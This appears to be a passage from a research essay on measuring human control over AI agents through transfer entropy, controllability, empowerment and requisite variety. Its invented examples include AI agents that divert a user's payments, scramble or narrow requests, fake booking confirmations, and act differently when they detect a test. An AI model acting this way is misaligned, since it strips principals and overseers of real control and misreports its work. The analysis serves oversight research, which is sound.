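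Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, explain this kind of failure by distinguishing how much knowing the source helps to predict the destination from how much changing the source would change the destination. They compared the two in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each switch between 0 and 1 according to a fixed rule about their own state and their neighbours' states. Much of the row settled into a repeating pattern in which each cell's own past was almost enough to predict its next state, so transfer entropy was close to zero. The causal effect was still strong, because setting a neighbour to a different value would have changed what happened next.

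Transfer entropy from each cell to its right-hand neighbour averaged 0.080 bits across the whole automaton, or 0.193 bits when Lizier and Prokopenko also conditioned on the other neighbouring cell. Their measure of causal effect averaged 0.523 bits. A person and an assistant with a steady routine are much like the background cells. The person's requests may keep the routine going, but they add little to a prediction based on the routine itself.

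### Common causes

Transfer entropy can also be positive when there is no influence. Suppose a calendar alert appears on half of all mornings, at random. Whenever it appears, a manager asks an AI agent for a sales report at nine, and the report arrives at ten. If the agent follows the calendar and never reads the manager's messages, the transfer entropy from messages to reports is still 1 bit.

Schreiber's remedy is to condition on the common cause, if the analyst knows what it is. Here this means measuring how much information the messages add once the alerts are known, which is zero. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) develops this approach into a measure called causation entropy. The paper also shows that in tree-shaped networks, transfer entropy without appropriate conditioning indicates many links that do not exist.

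In the calendar example, however, conditioning on the alerts also makes the measure miss real control. If the agent read the manager's messages and obeyed them, transfer entropy conditioned on the alerts would still be zero, because anyone who knows about the alert already knows what the manager asked for. This agent leaves the same log as one that doesn't read the messages, so no calculation from the log alone can distinguish them.

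### Effects with two causes

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) argue in *Information Flows?* that transfer entropy mishandles joint effects. In one of their examples, the next value of a series is the XOR of its current value and a random input. A lamp with a push-button works this way, since each press reverses the lamp's state. If someone presses the button at random half the time, the transfer entropy from button to lamp is 1 bit. But knowing whether the button was pressed does not help to predict whether the lamp is on unless one also knows whether it was on before. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from the button and the lamp's past together, and that transfer entropy wrongly assigns it to the button alone.

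As with Capdepuy's XOR gate, the person can choose the result only if they know the current state. Yet the transfer entropy is 1 bit even if the person cannot see the lamp and does not know its initial state.

The same paper describes an output that is the XOR of two independent random inputs. Imagine two supervisors who each set a switch, and an AI agent that goes ahead only if the switches differ. The transfer entropy from each supervisor to the agent is zero, although together they determine what the agent does. Causation entropy, which takes the other switch into account, gives each supervisor 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits of influence over a decision that contains only 1. If the principal is a group of people, their inputs are better treated as a single series, which gives the correct total of 1 bit.

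Both errors come from conditioning, which removes information that two sources share but adds information that they provide only together. James and colleagues argue that directed information has the same flaw because it is essentially a sum of transfer entropies. They accept transfer entropy as a measure of improved prediction but object to the claim that it measures a flow from one place to another.

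### Setting the request from outside

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, base their alternative on intervention. They compare it to tracing the course of a river by adding a dye that does not occur there naturally. Like empowerment, their measure, information flow, uses the probability of each outcome after somebody sets the action from outside. In the simplest case it is

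F(A → B) = Σ p(a) Σ p(b | set a) log₂ [p(b | set a) / Σ p(a′) p(b | set a′)].

The sums run over the possible actions a and outcomes b, and the last sum runs over all actions a′. The formula is the same as for mutual information, except that "b after setting a" replaces "b after observing a". In larger systems, the analyst can also hold other variables fixed.

Ay and Polani compare transfer entropy with information flow using two units that alternate between 0 and 1 and are always in opposite states. In one version, each unit copies the other's last state. In the other, each unit reverses its own last state, and the units are not connected. The two versions produce identical records, and transfer entropy is zero in both. Information flow between the units is 1 bit in the first version and zero in the second.

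Intervention resolves the calendar example in the same way. If the manager sent a message on a morning with no alert, only an agent that reads messages would respond with a report. Information flow from messages to reports is 1 bit for that agent and zero for the one that follows the calendar.

Accounting for an unused veto requires a further change. Ay and Polani's yes-or-no test for causal independence covers every action someone could set, so a working veto counts as a cause even if nobody uses it. But their formula measures what they describe as the "visible" contribution of a cause. It weights each action by how often it normally occurs, so a veto with probability zero contributes nothing.

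To fix this, we can replace the supervisor's habits with a test distribution that blocks half the payments. The flow is then 1 bit if the button works and zero if it does not. Testing all four requests equally often also reveals the narrowing assistant, which would score 1 bit while the obeying assistant would score 2 bits, whatever the user normally wants. If we choose the test distribution that maximizes the flow, the result is empowerment again. These changes don't help with the scrambling assistant, because information flow also doesn't depend on what the person wanted.

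James and colleagues conjecture that information flow also mishandles joint effects. The example of the two supervisors supports this. The flow from one switch to the agent is zero if the other switch varies at random, but 1 bit if the analyst holds the other switch fixed. Either choice is reasonable, so anyone who reports an information flow should also report what they held fixed.

Interventions take more work than reading a log, although the developer of an AI agent can often send test requests to a copy of it. Where intervention is impossible, Lizier and Prokopenko suggest a version of transfer entropy that conditions on all the other direct causes and includes only the history that has a direct effect. In their cellular automaton, this measure was 0.521 bits, almost equal to the information flow of 0.523 bits. But it can be badly wrong if important combinations of events never occur.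 For example, if some other source of fire is present every time a short circuit happens near flammable material, we cannot tell from the data that short circuits start fires. In the calendar example, the missing combination is a message without an alert.

### Experiments with people and robots

Two groups of researchers have used transfer entropy to study influence between people and robots. In *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for robot movements that affect how close people stand. Six participants talked to a human operator through a remotely controlled robot, in eight sessions that produced about 15 minutes of data. A neural network predicted the distance between person and robot from the previous two seconds of data, with and without the robot's movements in the first 1.5 seconds. Both predictions included the robot's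 movements in the last half-second, because the camera was on the robot, so the measured distance changed whenever the robot moved.

The end of the robot's forward moves and the start of its backward moves stood out as influential. People tended to step back once the robot had stopped approaching, but followed it as soon as it began to retreat. Turning on the spot made little difference. These patterns are plausible, but the sample is very small, and an operator who reacts to the participant could create some of the same correlations. This influence also runs from the robot to the person, so it doesn't measure human control.

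In *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang, Croft and Burke (2026) studied transfer entropy in the direction that matters for control. They trained software agents to play a game in which two players approach each other along a corridor. Each player has to either meet or pass the other, and neither knows the other's objective. Some agents received a bonus for transfer entropy from the other player's recent behaviour to their own next move, some received a penalty for it, and some received neither.

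In simulation, two ordinary agents with the same objective succeeded 63.5% of the time. The success rate rose to 77.0% when one of them had trained with the bonus and to 91.7% when both had. Two agents trained with the penalty succeeded 49.7% of the time, no better than random moves. Responsiveness was a disadvantage when the objectives conflicted, and ordinary agents beat agents trained with the bonus 63.4% of the time. That may be desirable for anyone who wants robots to give way to people.

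The effects on people were much weaker. Twenty-six participants each played 100 rounds on a screen with each type of agent. When the objectives matched, participants succeeded more often with the bonus-trained agent than with the penalty-trained one (p = 0.022), but no other difference between two types of agent was statistically significant. In a physical corridor, 21 people played 80 rounds with each of two versions of a robot. They did better with the bonus version than with the penalty version when the objectives matched, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057), and there was no clear difference when the objectives conflicted.

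Jiang and colleagues calculated the bonus from the agent's policy instead of a log of past games. They measured how unpredictable the agent's next move was given the other player's recent behaviour, then compared this with how unpredictable it was after averaging over everything the other player might have done, weighted equally. The calculation therefore included behaviour the other player might never show, which makes it somewhat closer to a test distribution than to ordinary transfer entropy.

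Another experiment used the bonus to reward a simulated car in motorway traffic for responding to the vehicles around it. With larger bonuses, the car drove faster, left smaller gaps and had more collisions. Large penalties for responding also led to more collisions, because the car largely ignored other traffic. Transfer entropy does not distinguish between responding to another driver by making room and responding by closing the gap.

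## What does controllability measure?

Controllability is a yes-or-no measure of whether suitable inputs can bring a system to every state. An engineer works it out from a model of the system, without using any record of past behaviour. Transfer entropy needs only such a record, which contains little about options that nobody has used.

### Kalman's rank test

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman looked for general laws of control like those that Claude Shannon's information theory had provided for communication. He asked, among other things, which properties of a machine or process limit what anyone can make it do. His answer starts from the system's state, the smallest set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future behavior. A state is controllable if some input brings it to zero in finite time, and the system is completely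 controllable if every state is controllable. Gilbert (1963) quotes another version of Kalman's definition, in which inputs can take the system from any state to any other. The two versions are equivalent for the linear systems in this section.

In a linear system, doubling every input doubles its effects. Over one time step, the state changes according to

x′ = Ax + Bu.

Here x is the current state (a column of n numbers), x′ is the next state, and u is the input. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, and B describes which parts of the state the input affects directly.

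If the system starts at zero, an input u₀ moves it to Bu₀. After another step with input u₁ it is at ABu₀ + Bu₁, and so on. After n steps, the reachable states are therefore all the combinations of the columns of

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B].

The system is controllable if this matrix has rank n, meaning its columns point in n independent directions. Kalman showed that once a column adds no new direction, no later column does either, so waiting longer doesn't help. He gave a matching test for systems that change continuously.

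### An AI that cancels its principal's influence

Here is an invented example with two numbers in the state. The first, x₁, is the balance of a savings account, and the second, x₂, is a monthly payment into it, with negative payments counting as withdrawals. Each month the account receives the payment, and its owner can raise or lower the next payment by u:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂

x₂′ = x₂ + u.

A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B is the column (0, 1) because the owner changes only the payment. AB is the column (1, 1), which points in a different direction from B, so the rank is 2 and the owner can steer both numbers. For example, the owner can have £1,000 in the account after two months, with no further payments, by raising the payment to £1,000 and then cancelling it.

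Suppose an AI agent manages the account and moves each payment elsewhere as soon as it arrives. The balance then follows x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ − x₂ = x₁. AB becomes (0, 1), the same as B, so the rank falls to 1. The owner can still set the payment to any amount, but can no longer change the balance.

The rank test correctly classes this system as uncontrollable, but it would class the system as controllable if the AI left even a small fraction ε of each payment in the account. AB would then be (ε, 1), which differs in direction from B for any nonzero ε. However, moving the balance by 1 in two steps would take an input of size 1/ε. If the AI left 1% of each payment, the owner would have to pay in £100,000 to have £1,000 two months later.

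The owner could instead pay £1,000 a month for 100 months. Kalman's definition requires only that the time be finite, so a wait of more than eight years still counts as control.

### How much effort control takes

Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, object to the rank test for this reason. It is qualitative, and many systems that pass it would need enormous inputs to reach some states. They measure effort as energy, the sum of the squared inputs, and calculate it from a matrix called the controllability Gramian. For T steps and starting from zero, this is

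W = BBᵀ + AB(AB)ᵀ + … + Aᵀ⁻¹B(Aᵀ⁻¹B)ᵀ,

where the raised T after a matrix or bracket means that rows and columns swap places, and the exponent T − 1 in the last term is a power. The least energy that brings the system to state x is xᵀW⁻¹x.

In the savings example with two steps, W has the rows (ε², ε) and (ε, 2). Moving the balance by 1 and returning the payment to zero takes energy 2/ε², which is 2 without the AI's interference and 20,000 when the AI leaves 1% of each payment.

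*Centrality measures and the role of non-normality for network control energy reduction* (2018) explains that moving the state one unit along an eigenvector of W takes an energy of 1/λ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The direction with the smallest eigenvalue therefore takes the most energy. If that eigenvalue is zero, some states are unreachable and the system fails the rank test.

Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a chain of n nodes in which each node passes half its value to the next and an outsider can act only on the first. The chain is controllable at any length, but each additional node quadruples the worst-case energy needed to control it. With 11 nodes, moving the last one by 1 takes an input of 1,024. A principal would face much the same problem if instructions passed through ten layers of AI sub-agents, each responding half as strongly as the one before.

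They also prove that in stable, symmetric networks with a fixed number of control points, the worst-case energy grows exponentially with the size of the network. To keep the energy constant, the number of control points has to grow in proportion to the network. Networks of AI agents are unlikely to be linear or symmetric, but the result is a reason to doubt that a few supervisors could steer an ever larger number of agents.

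Real systems can also pass the rank test without being controllable in practice. According to *A practical guide to methodological considerations* (2019), models of brain networks are controllable from any single region, but reaching some states would take very large amounts of energy. The smallest eigenvalue can be so close to zero that it is hard to compute accurately.

There are several ways to turn the Gramian into a single score. A common one is the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, which is easy to maximise. But Pasqualetti and colleagues warn that a high trace does not guarantee controllability. In the savings example, the trace is 3 when the AI leaves the payments alone and still 2 when it takes all of them, even though the owner then has no influence over the balance.

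Effort matters even more when a problem grows by itself. Kalman noted that if inputs have a maximum size, the parts of a linear system that grow on their own can be brought back only from a limited region. Suppose the number of errors in an AI agent's records doubles every day, and after each doubling its principal can correct up to 100 of them. The principal can remove all the errors in a week if there are 99 at the start, but can never catch up if there are 101. Both cases pass the rank test for controllability because the test assumes unlimited inputs.

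### From effort to empowerment

Empowerment can be calculated from the same Gramian if the system is linear and its noise is normally distributed. Salge and colleagues write the final state as S = TA + Z. In their notation, A is the whole sequence of actions, T is the matrix that turns it into a final state, and Z is noise. In the savings example, the columns of T are AB and B from the rank test.

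The result is finite because the model assumes noise and limits the size of payments. Without noise, someone could encode unlimited information in the decimal places of a single payment, and without a size limit, they could choose amounts so far apart that noise no longer mattered. Salge and colleagues therefore cap the average energy of the actions at a value P, which they call power.

The channel then splits into separate channels, one for each of T's singular directions, the independent directions in which actions move the state. Their capacities add up:

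E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + λᵢPᵢ / N), where the maximum runs over all ways of dividing P into the shares Pᵢ.

N is the variance of the noise, and each λᵢ is a squared singular value of T and also an eigenvalue of the Gramian. A method called water-filling finds the best division of power. It gives power to the strongest direction first. Once the return on additional power there falls to what the next direction offers, it divides further power between the two.

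*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) derives a corresponding method for continuous time and describes empowerment as a generalisation of controllability. The table compares the measures for the savings example, with money in thousands of pounds, a noise variance of 1 and a power of 100 over two months.

| Share of each payment the AI leaves | Rank | Smallest eigenvalue of W | Energy to move the balance by 1 | Empowerment (bits) |
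|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.38 | 2 | 5.69 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.00005 | 20,000 | 3.83 |
| None | 1 | 0 | Impossible | 3.83 |

The rank test puts the AI that leaves 1% in the same class as the AI that leaves everything. Empowerment gives the 1% case almost exactly the same score as the AI that leaves nothing, which seems much closer to the owner's situation. The two measures agree only for an owner with vast resources. With 1% left, water-filling gives no power to the weaker direction until P exceeds about 20,000. Beyond that, each quadrupling of power eventually adds 1 bit for every controllable direction, so the rank determines how fast empowerment grows.

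Because of this dependence on power, the same AI can be better for one person and worse for another. For example, one assistant might double the effect of its user's inputs in one direction and block them in another, while a second passes on inputs in both directions unchanged. With a power of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the user has 1.16 bits of empowerment with the first assistant and 0.58 with the second. With a power of 100, the user has 4.32 bits with the first and 5.67 with the second. Salge and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulated pendulum. As they made its motor stronger, a new peak of empowerment appeared around the position where the pendulum hangs straight down.

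Tiomkin and colleagues also found that a longer horizon does not always matter. In their simulated system, capacity levelled off as the control signal grew longer, because the effects of old inputs gradually faded. Only inputs within a recent window made much difference, so the system's dynamics can guide the choice of horizon. The savings account has no such limit, since a payment that stays in the account affects the balance indefinitely.

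Most real systems are not linear, but *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) shows that for small inputs the calculation reduces to the linear case. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, use this kind of approximation to steer simulated robots. They approximate around each sequence of actions the robot might carry out, rather than around doing nothing. A hopping robot whose only goal was empowerment got up after a fall and settled into a crouch, which gave it more control than standing straight.

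The approximation is a weakness when an AI agent treats large and small requests differently. If the agent passed on payments of up to £100 in full and diverted anything larger, a model based on small changes would indicate that the owner had complete control.

### Controllability and observability

Kalman paired controllability with observability. A system is observable if someone can work out its state from a finite series of measurements. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as essentially a combination of both properties, because it measures how much an agent can influence the world and how much of that influence it can perceive. They note that the control-theory measures count dimensions, so their values are whole numbers, while empowerment can take any value from zero upwards. They add that empowerment applies to any system with well-defined probabilities, including nonlinear ones.

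Measuring a person's influence over what they see can hide a loss of control, as with the booking assistant that displays confirmations but never books anything. If the account owner sees only the monthly payment and never the balance, empowerment measured this way is 3.83 bits in all three rows of the table.

The comparison with observability is also inexact. An owner who sees only the balance can work out the payment from two successive statements, provided the AI leaves some of it in the account, so the system is observable. But under the usual definition, which counts only the last observation, this owner has 3.33 bits of empowerment even when the AI takes nothing.

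Observability also limits what anyone can learn by testing an AI from outside. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that a linear system's input-output relation determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. Test payments would reveal that money was leaving the account, but not whether the AI had spent it or invested it in a hidden fund.

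### Controllability when outcomes are uncertain

Kalman's definition of controllability assumes that each input has a definite effect. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, extended it to random outcomes. They call a system perfectly controllable in state x if, for every possible final state x′, at least one control input c leads there with probability 1. They proved that this is true exactly when there is a way of choosing inputs, p(c | x), that gives every final state some chance of occurring and also satisfies

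H(X′ | x, C) = 0.

The equation requires that someone who knows the starting state and the input has no uncertainty about the result. Both conditions must hold for the same way of choosing inputs. The assistant that always brings tea on request but brings coffee only half the time is therefore not perfectly controllable. Someone who only ever asks for tea has no uncertainty about the result but no chance of getting coffee, and if they sometimes ask for coffee, the uncertainty is no longer zero.

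Touchette and Lloyd call the remaining uncertainty the control loss. For the assistant that delivers the wrong outcome 10% of the time, the control loss is 0.63 bits, which is the difference between its capacity of 1.37 bits and a perfect assistant's 2 bits. Averaged over starting states, the smallest achievable loss is at most the entropy of the noise that affects the system. It is zero only if the noise doesn't affect the final state, given the starting state and the input. When a person acts through an AI agent, that noise includes any randomness in the agent's own behaviour, so an agent that makes random choices can be perfectly controllable only if those choices don't affect the outcome.

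### Results for the five assistants

We apply this condition to the five example assistants by treating the request as the control input and the delivered outcome as the final state.

| Assistant | Can requests produce every outcome? | Does the request determine the outcome? | Perfectly controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores | No | Yes | No |
| Scrambles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
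| Persuades | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrows | No | Yes | No |

The assistants that pass the controllability test are the ones with the full 2 bits of empowerment. Controllability therefore misses the same problems with the scrambling and persuading assistants that empowerment misses. Unlike empowerment, it also does not distinguish the ignoring assistant, which leaves its user no choice, from the narrowing assistant, which leaves two options.

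The standard is too strict in one way. An assistant that did everything its user asked except help make a nerve agent would fail, just like one that ignored every request. The obvious remedy is to require only that the person can reach every outcome on a chosen list, much as engineers sometimes ask only whether they can control a system's outputs, but then someone has to decide what belongs on the list.

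The standard is also too lenient in one respect, because it requires only that the person can reach a state, not that they can stay there. An AI agent that carried out every order and undid the result the next day could still pass.

### Knowing which input to send

Controllability guarantees that a suitable input exists, but the person still has to find it. For linear systems, Kalman's paper gives a rule that calculates the input from the current state and the constants that describe the system, so the person needs to know both.

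Suppose the account owner has an overdraft of £1,000. If the AI doesn't interfere, Kalman's rule, u = −(x₁ + 2x₂), clears the overdraft in two months. If the AI leaves only a fraction ε of each payment, the correct rule becomes u = −(x₁/ε + 2x₂). An owner who doesn't know this and keeps to the original rule reduces the overdraft by only a fraction ε every two months. With ε at 1%, they would still owe about £886 after two years.

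An AI that reversed the effect of payments would do more damage. Suppose it withdrew twice the amount of every payment, so that x₁′ = x₁ − x₂. The rank, the eigenvalues of the Gramian and the empowerment would all be the same as with no interference, because an owner who knew about the reversal could make withdrawals instead of payments. But an owner who kept following the original rule would see the overdraft double every two months, reaching £64,000 after a year. This is the same problem as with the scrambling assistant, except that each attempt to correct the overdraft increases it.

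In a system this simple, the owner could discover the reversal with one or two test payments. But Kalman was writing about controlling an "unalterable plant", a machine or process whose workings are taken as given. A capable AI agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, or change its behaviour in response to the person's strategy. A model can include those reactions, and the system may still be formally controllable. But to use that control, the person would need to know how the AI will react to each thing they might do, and the AI may know that much better than they do.

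## How much information must pass between human and AI for control to be possible?

To control a system, a person needs information about its state to choose the right input, and must then send that choice to the system. Channel capacity, which can be used to measure a person's influence, therefore also limits their oversight. Someone who receives or sends too few bits cannot correct an AI agent, even one that would accept any correction.

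### Requisite variety

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes regulation as a game with a fixed table of outcomes, in which each row is a disturbance and each column is a possible response. The regulator sees the disturbance, chooses a response, and tries to keep the outcomes to as few different values as possible.

Suppose an AI agent's invoices are too high by a whole number of pounds from 0 to 15, with every error equally likely. A supervisor who sees the error can take off £0, £4, £8 or £12. She can bring every error down to between £0 and £3, but however she uses these deductions, at least four different errors remain possible. The sixteen original errors have 4 bits of variation, and four possible deductions can remove at most 2 of those bits.

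This is an example of Ashby's law of requisite variety. With r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c different outcomes remain. In bits,

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

The law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. This is true of the invoices, since taking £4 off two different errors leaves two different errors. It would not be true if the supervisor could cancel an invoice, because cancelling has the same result for all sixteen errors. She could then remove all 4 bits with a single response, without looking at the error.

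The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. If the supervisor could subtract only £0, £1, £2 or £3, she could still reduce the errors to four values: £0, £4, £8 and £12. The remaining variation would again be 2 bits, but the average error would be £6 instead of £1.50.

Ashby extended the law to cases where some disturbances have the same effect, and to disturbances that are not equally likely. We can write his general result as

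H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − I(D; R).

D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. K is the number of bits of variation that disappear even if the response never changes. The last term is the mutual information between disturbance and response, so only responses that depend on the disturbance help. A supervisor who chose one of the four deductions at random would have 2 bits of variety in her responses but would not reduce the variation in the errors. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

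### What a bit of feedback is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a similar bound for any system whose state X a controller observes and then changes with an action C:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

The left side is the entropy that the controller removes with feedback. On the right, ΔH(open) is the most entropy any action could remove without feedback, and I(X; C) is the information about the state that the controller gathers and uses.

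Their main example is a single bit, which the controller can leave alone or flip. Similarly, suppose an AI agent's decisions are right half the time, and a reviewer can let each one stand or reverse it. If she doesn't look at the decisions, she can't reduce the uncertainty, because reversing all of them still leaves half right. If she can tell right from wrong perfectly, she gathers 1 bit of information per decision and removes 1 bit of uncertainty, so every final decision is right. If her judgement is correct 90% of the time, both amounts fall to 0.53 bits, and 90% of the final decisions are right.

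A reviewer who always mistakes right for wrong and wrong for right also gathers 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy, but every final decision is wrong. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, and this case shows why it isn't sufficient.

Under the bound, one bit of observation can let a person remove over one bit more entropy than they could have removed without looking. Suppose a machine has one of four equally likely faults. One remedy repairs either of the first two faults and does nothing for the others, and a second remedy repairs either of the last two. Applying one of them blindly reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. If the person learns which pair the fault belongs to, which is one bit of information, they can repair the machine every time and remove all 2 bits, 1.5 more than they would remove by acting blindly.

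In their longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd therefore define the open-loop term as the largest reduction from any starting distribution, including one where the fault is already known to be in the first pair. A person with powerful remedies can thus do a lot with little information, or even with none, as when they cancel an invoice.

### Keeping up with a growing error

Many systems create new uncertainty at every step, so the person overseeing them needs a steady supply of information. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum for linear systems. If the state grows by a factor |λ| per step in some independent direction (an unstable mode), stabilising the system takes a rate of

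R > Σ log₂|λ| bits per step, summed over the unstable modes.

Suppose an AI trading agent's deviation from its owner's target quadruples every day. The owner can correct it by any amount, but relies on a daily report to know how large it is. If she knows today that the deviation lies within a £100 range, tomorrow she will know it only to within a £400 range. Her corrections shift this range but don't narrow it. A 2-bit report can indicate which quarter of the range the deviation is in, which narrows the range back to £100. So 2 bits a day only keeps her uncertainty constant, and she needs more than that to bring the deviation down to zero. With a 1-bit report, the range would double every day and exceed £100,000 after ten days.

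If a second mode doubled every day, the owner would need more than 3 bits a day in total. Modes that shrink on their own need no bits. Checking less often doesn't reduce the information needed, because a weekly report would have to carry more than 14 bits. The range would also grow more than 16,000-fold between reports.

Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015), in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, point out that researchers who defined the data rate differently arrived at the same threshold. But this threshold is only the rate needed to keep the deviation from growing without limit, and closer control takes more information. For example, suppose random shocks with a variance of 1 also affect the deviation each day, and corrections carry no penalty. Keeping the average squared deviation at 2 then takes at least 2.5 bits a day, and keeping it at 1.1 takes about 3.7.

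These numbers are small, since a written report can easily contain thousands of bits. The requirement is harder to meet when errors grow at the speed of a computer. If the deviation quadrupled with each of 10,000 trades a day, the owner would need more than 20,000 bits a day, and a report that arrived in the evening would be far too late.

### Reports that nobody designed

The classical theorem assumes that somebody has measured the state perfectly and can choose how to encode it. People who oversee AI agents often have to work with whatever logs and messages they get. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to observations that the controller cannot redesign, including ones with distortion and unusual noise.

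The same threshold provably applies to the observations, which must carry directed information about the unstable modes at a rate of at least Σ log₂|λ| to keep the state within bounds. *Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations* (2026), an earlier paper on the problem, notes that directed information separates the sensor's new information from the effects of the controller's own feedback.

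Li and colleagues also give a test that can show that control is impossible. Suppose the owner sees the deviation on a dashboard with normally distributed noise. If the variance of the next reading, given all the earlier ones, is never more than 10 times the variance of the noise, each reading carries at most ½ log₂ 10 ≈ 1.66 bits. No strategy can then stabilise a deviation that quadruples between readings, because that takes at least 2 bits per reading, which would require a ratio of at least 16.

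A rate above the threshold is not always enough. The owner might know that the deviation is almost exactly £1,000 without knowing whether it is positive or negative. Her uncertainty in bits would be small, but any estimate she made would be far off at least half the time. Li and colleagues therefore add a term to the threshold for how far the controller's beliefs are from a normal distribution. For systems without random shocks, and under some further conditions on those beliefs, a rate above this higher threshold is enough to bring the state to zero. In these results the controller's corrections always take effect as intended, which is in doubt with an AI agent.

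### Human feedback as a bottleneck

Information also has to travel from the human to the AI. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models people's feedback to language models during training as a two-stage channel. A person first turns what they want into a judgement, then expresses that judgement as a rating or a comment. The channel's total capacity is at most the smaller of the two stages' capacities, and Cao thinks the first stage is typically the bottleneck.

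The lower bound on error uses Fano's inequality, a standard result on guessing from limited information. If there are M equally likely targets and each response is simply right or wrong, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

If there are 1,024 possible targets and a person can convey only 4 bits, the model will choose the wrong target at least half the time. Getting the error rate down to 10% would take at least 8 bits. The error rate also depends on how the person uses those bits. Someone who states their exact target 40% of the time and otherwise says nothing conveys 4 bits on average, and the model would be wrong about 60% of the time. If they instead always gave one of 16 possible ratings, the model would be wrong at least 98% of the time.

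Cao concludes that, for a given capacity and range of targets, collecting more labels cannot push the error below this floor. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the AI receives one signal about each target. If a person instead answered three separate questions about one lasting goal, the answers could carry up to 12 bits in total, and the floor for 1,024 targets would fall to zero. More questions would not help if the person's own judgement had already lost the information, because repeating a mistaken judgement doesn't correct it. Cao's conclusion is therefore stronger when the limit is in how people form judgements than when it is in how they express them.

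The upper bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained model can do on new cases than on its training data. The allowance for this gap is

√[(KL + ln(1/δ)) / 2m],

where m is the number of labels, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and KL measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. Cao shows that KL is on average at most m times the capacity, plus some other terms. But if capacity is all we know, the m cancels, and the allowance can be as large as √(C/2) however many labels there are, with C in natural units. Above about 2.9 bits of capacity this exceeds 1, the largest possible error rate, so the capacity gives no guarantee. The lower bound is the more useful half of the result.

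Cao also suggests that once a model has used all the real information in the feedback, further training teaches it quirks of the channel, such as people's preference for flattery. This is consistent with reports of sycophantic models, but so are other explanations.

### Do AI agents vary too much for people to oversee?

Ashby applied his law to dictators, and wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power". Some writers now apply it to people who oversee AI agents. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue that agents' behaviour becomes vastly more varied as companies add agents and tools, while human cognitive variety stays fixed, so unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". They give the requirement for successful oversight as

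H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O),

where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the overseer's. But the right side is the mutual information between A and O, which can never exceed H(O). Every overseer meets this requirement, including one who is asleep, so it cannot show that oversight fails.

Ashby's law supports a different condition, H(O) ≥ H(A) − K, for an overseer who has to hold the outcome constant, and an overseer can fail to meet it. But hardly anyone needs a constant outcome. Ashby counted regulation as successful if the outcome stayed within an acceptable set.

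Suppose 10,000 agents each take one of 1,024 equally likely actions every minute. Together they produce 100,000 bits of behaviour a minute, far too much for one supervisor to follow. But if only one action in 10,000 is unacceptable, identifying the unacceptable ones takes about 15 bits a minute. Choosing among 16 remedies for each adds about 4 bits a minute. The supervisor doesn't need to respond to the rest of the variation, such as how an agent words a routine email.

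The number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, but their entropy in bits grows at most in proportion to that number, and more slowly if the agents behave alike. Such similarity is a constraint, and Ashby considered finding constraints the only hope for a regulator with fixed capacity. If 10,000 copies of a model share a fault, it needs only one diagnosis, although it may cause 10,000 failures at once.

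However, something has to separate the bad actions from the good ones, and this can be hard when individually harmless actions are harmful in combination. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on legal oversight of agents, similarly argues that a legal condition can be regulated only if someone makes it measurable, senses it through some channel, and connects it to a decision rule and an intervention. The paper also uses Ashby's law to argue that a one-off audit alone is inadequate oversight for agents that keep generating new behaviour, but calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". That description also seems to fit Telukunta and colleagues' argument.

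Their practical advice is sounder. Telukunta and colleagues recommend automated triage, summaries and rules for escalating serious cases, with enough capacity for peak rather than average activity. Another option is to reduce the variety of actions available to the agent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people need not review every action by hand if limited permissions and automated checks keep an agent's important actions within bounds that people can assess. Restricting an agent from 1,024 possible actions to 16 reduces its maximum variety from 10 bits per action to 4.

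### Delegation and summaries

Ashby's answer to limited capacity was to regulate in stages. In one of his examples, keeping a water bath at a constant temperature takes 100 corrections a day. If each correction is a choice between heating and cooling, that comes to 36,500 bits a year. If designing a thermostat takes only 1,000 bits, a person can get the same result with less than a thirtieth of the information. The law still holds, because the thermostat gets the rest of its information directly from the water.

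Ashby showed that if a regulator can hold the outcome at any target despite all disturbances, whoever sets the target has complete control over the outcome. A passenger choosing among 16 destinations has to give the driver only 4 bits, even though the driver responds to thousands of events on the way. On this view, an AI agent that handles huge amounts of variety might increase its principal's control.

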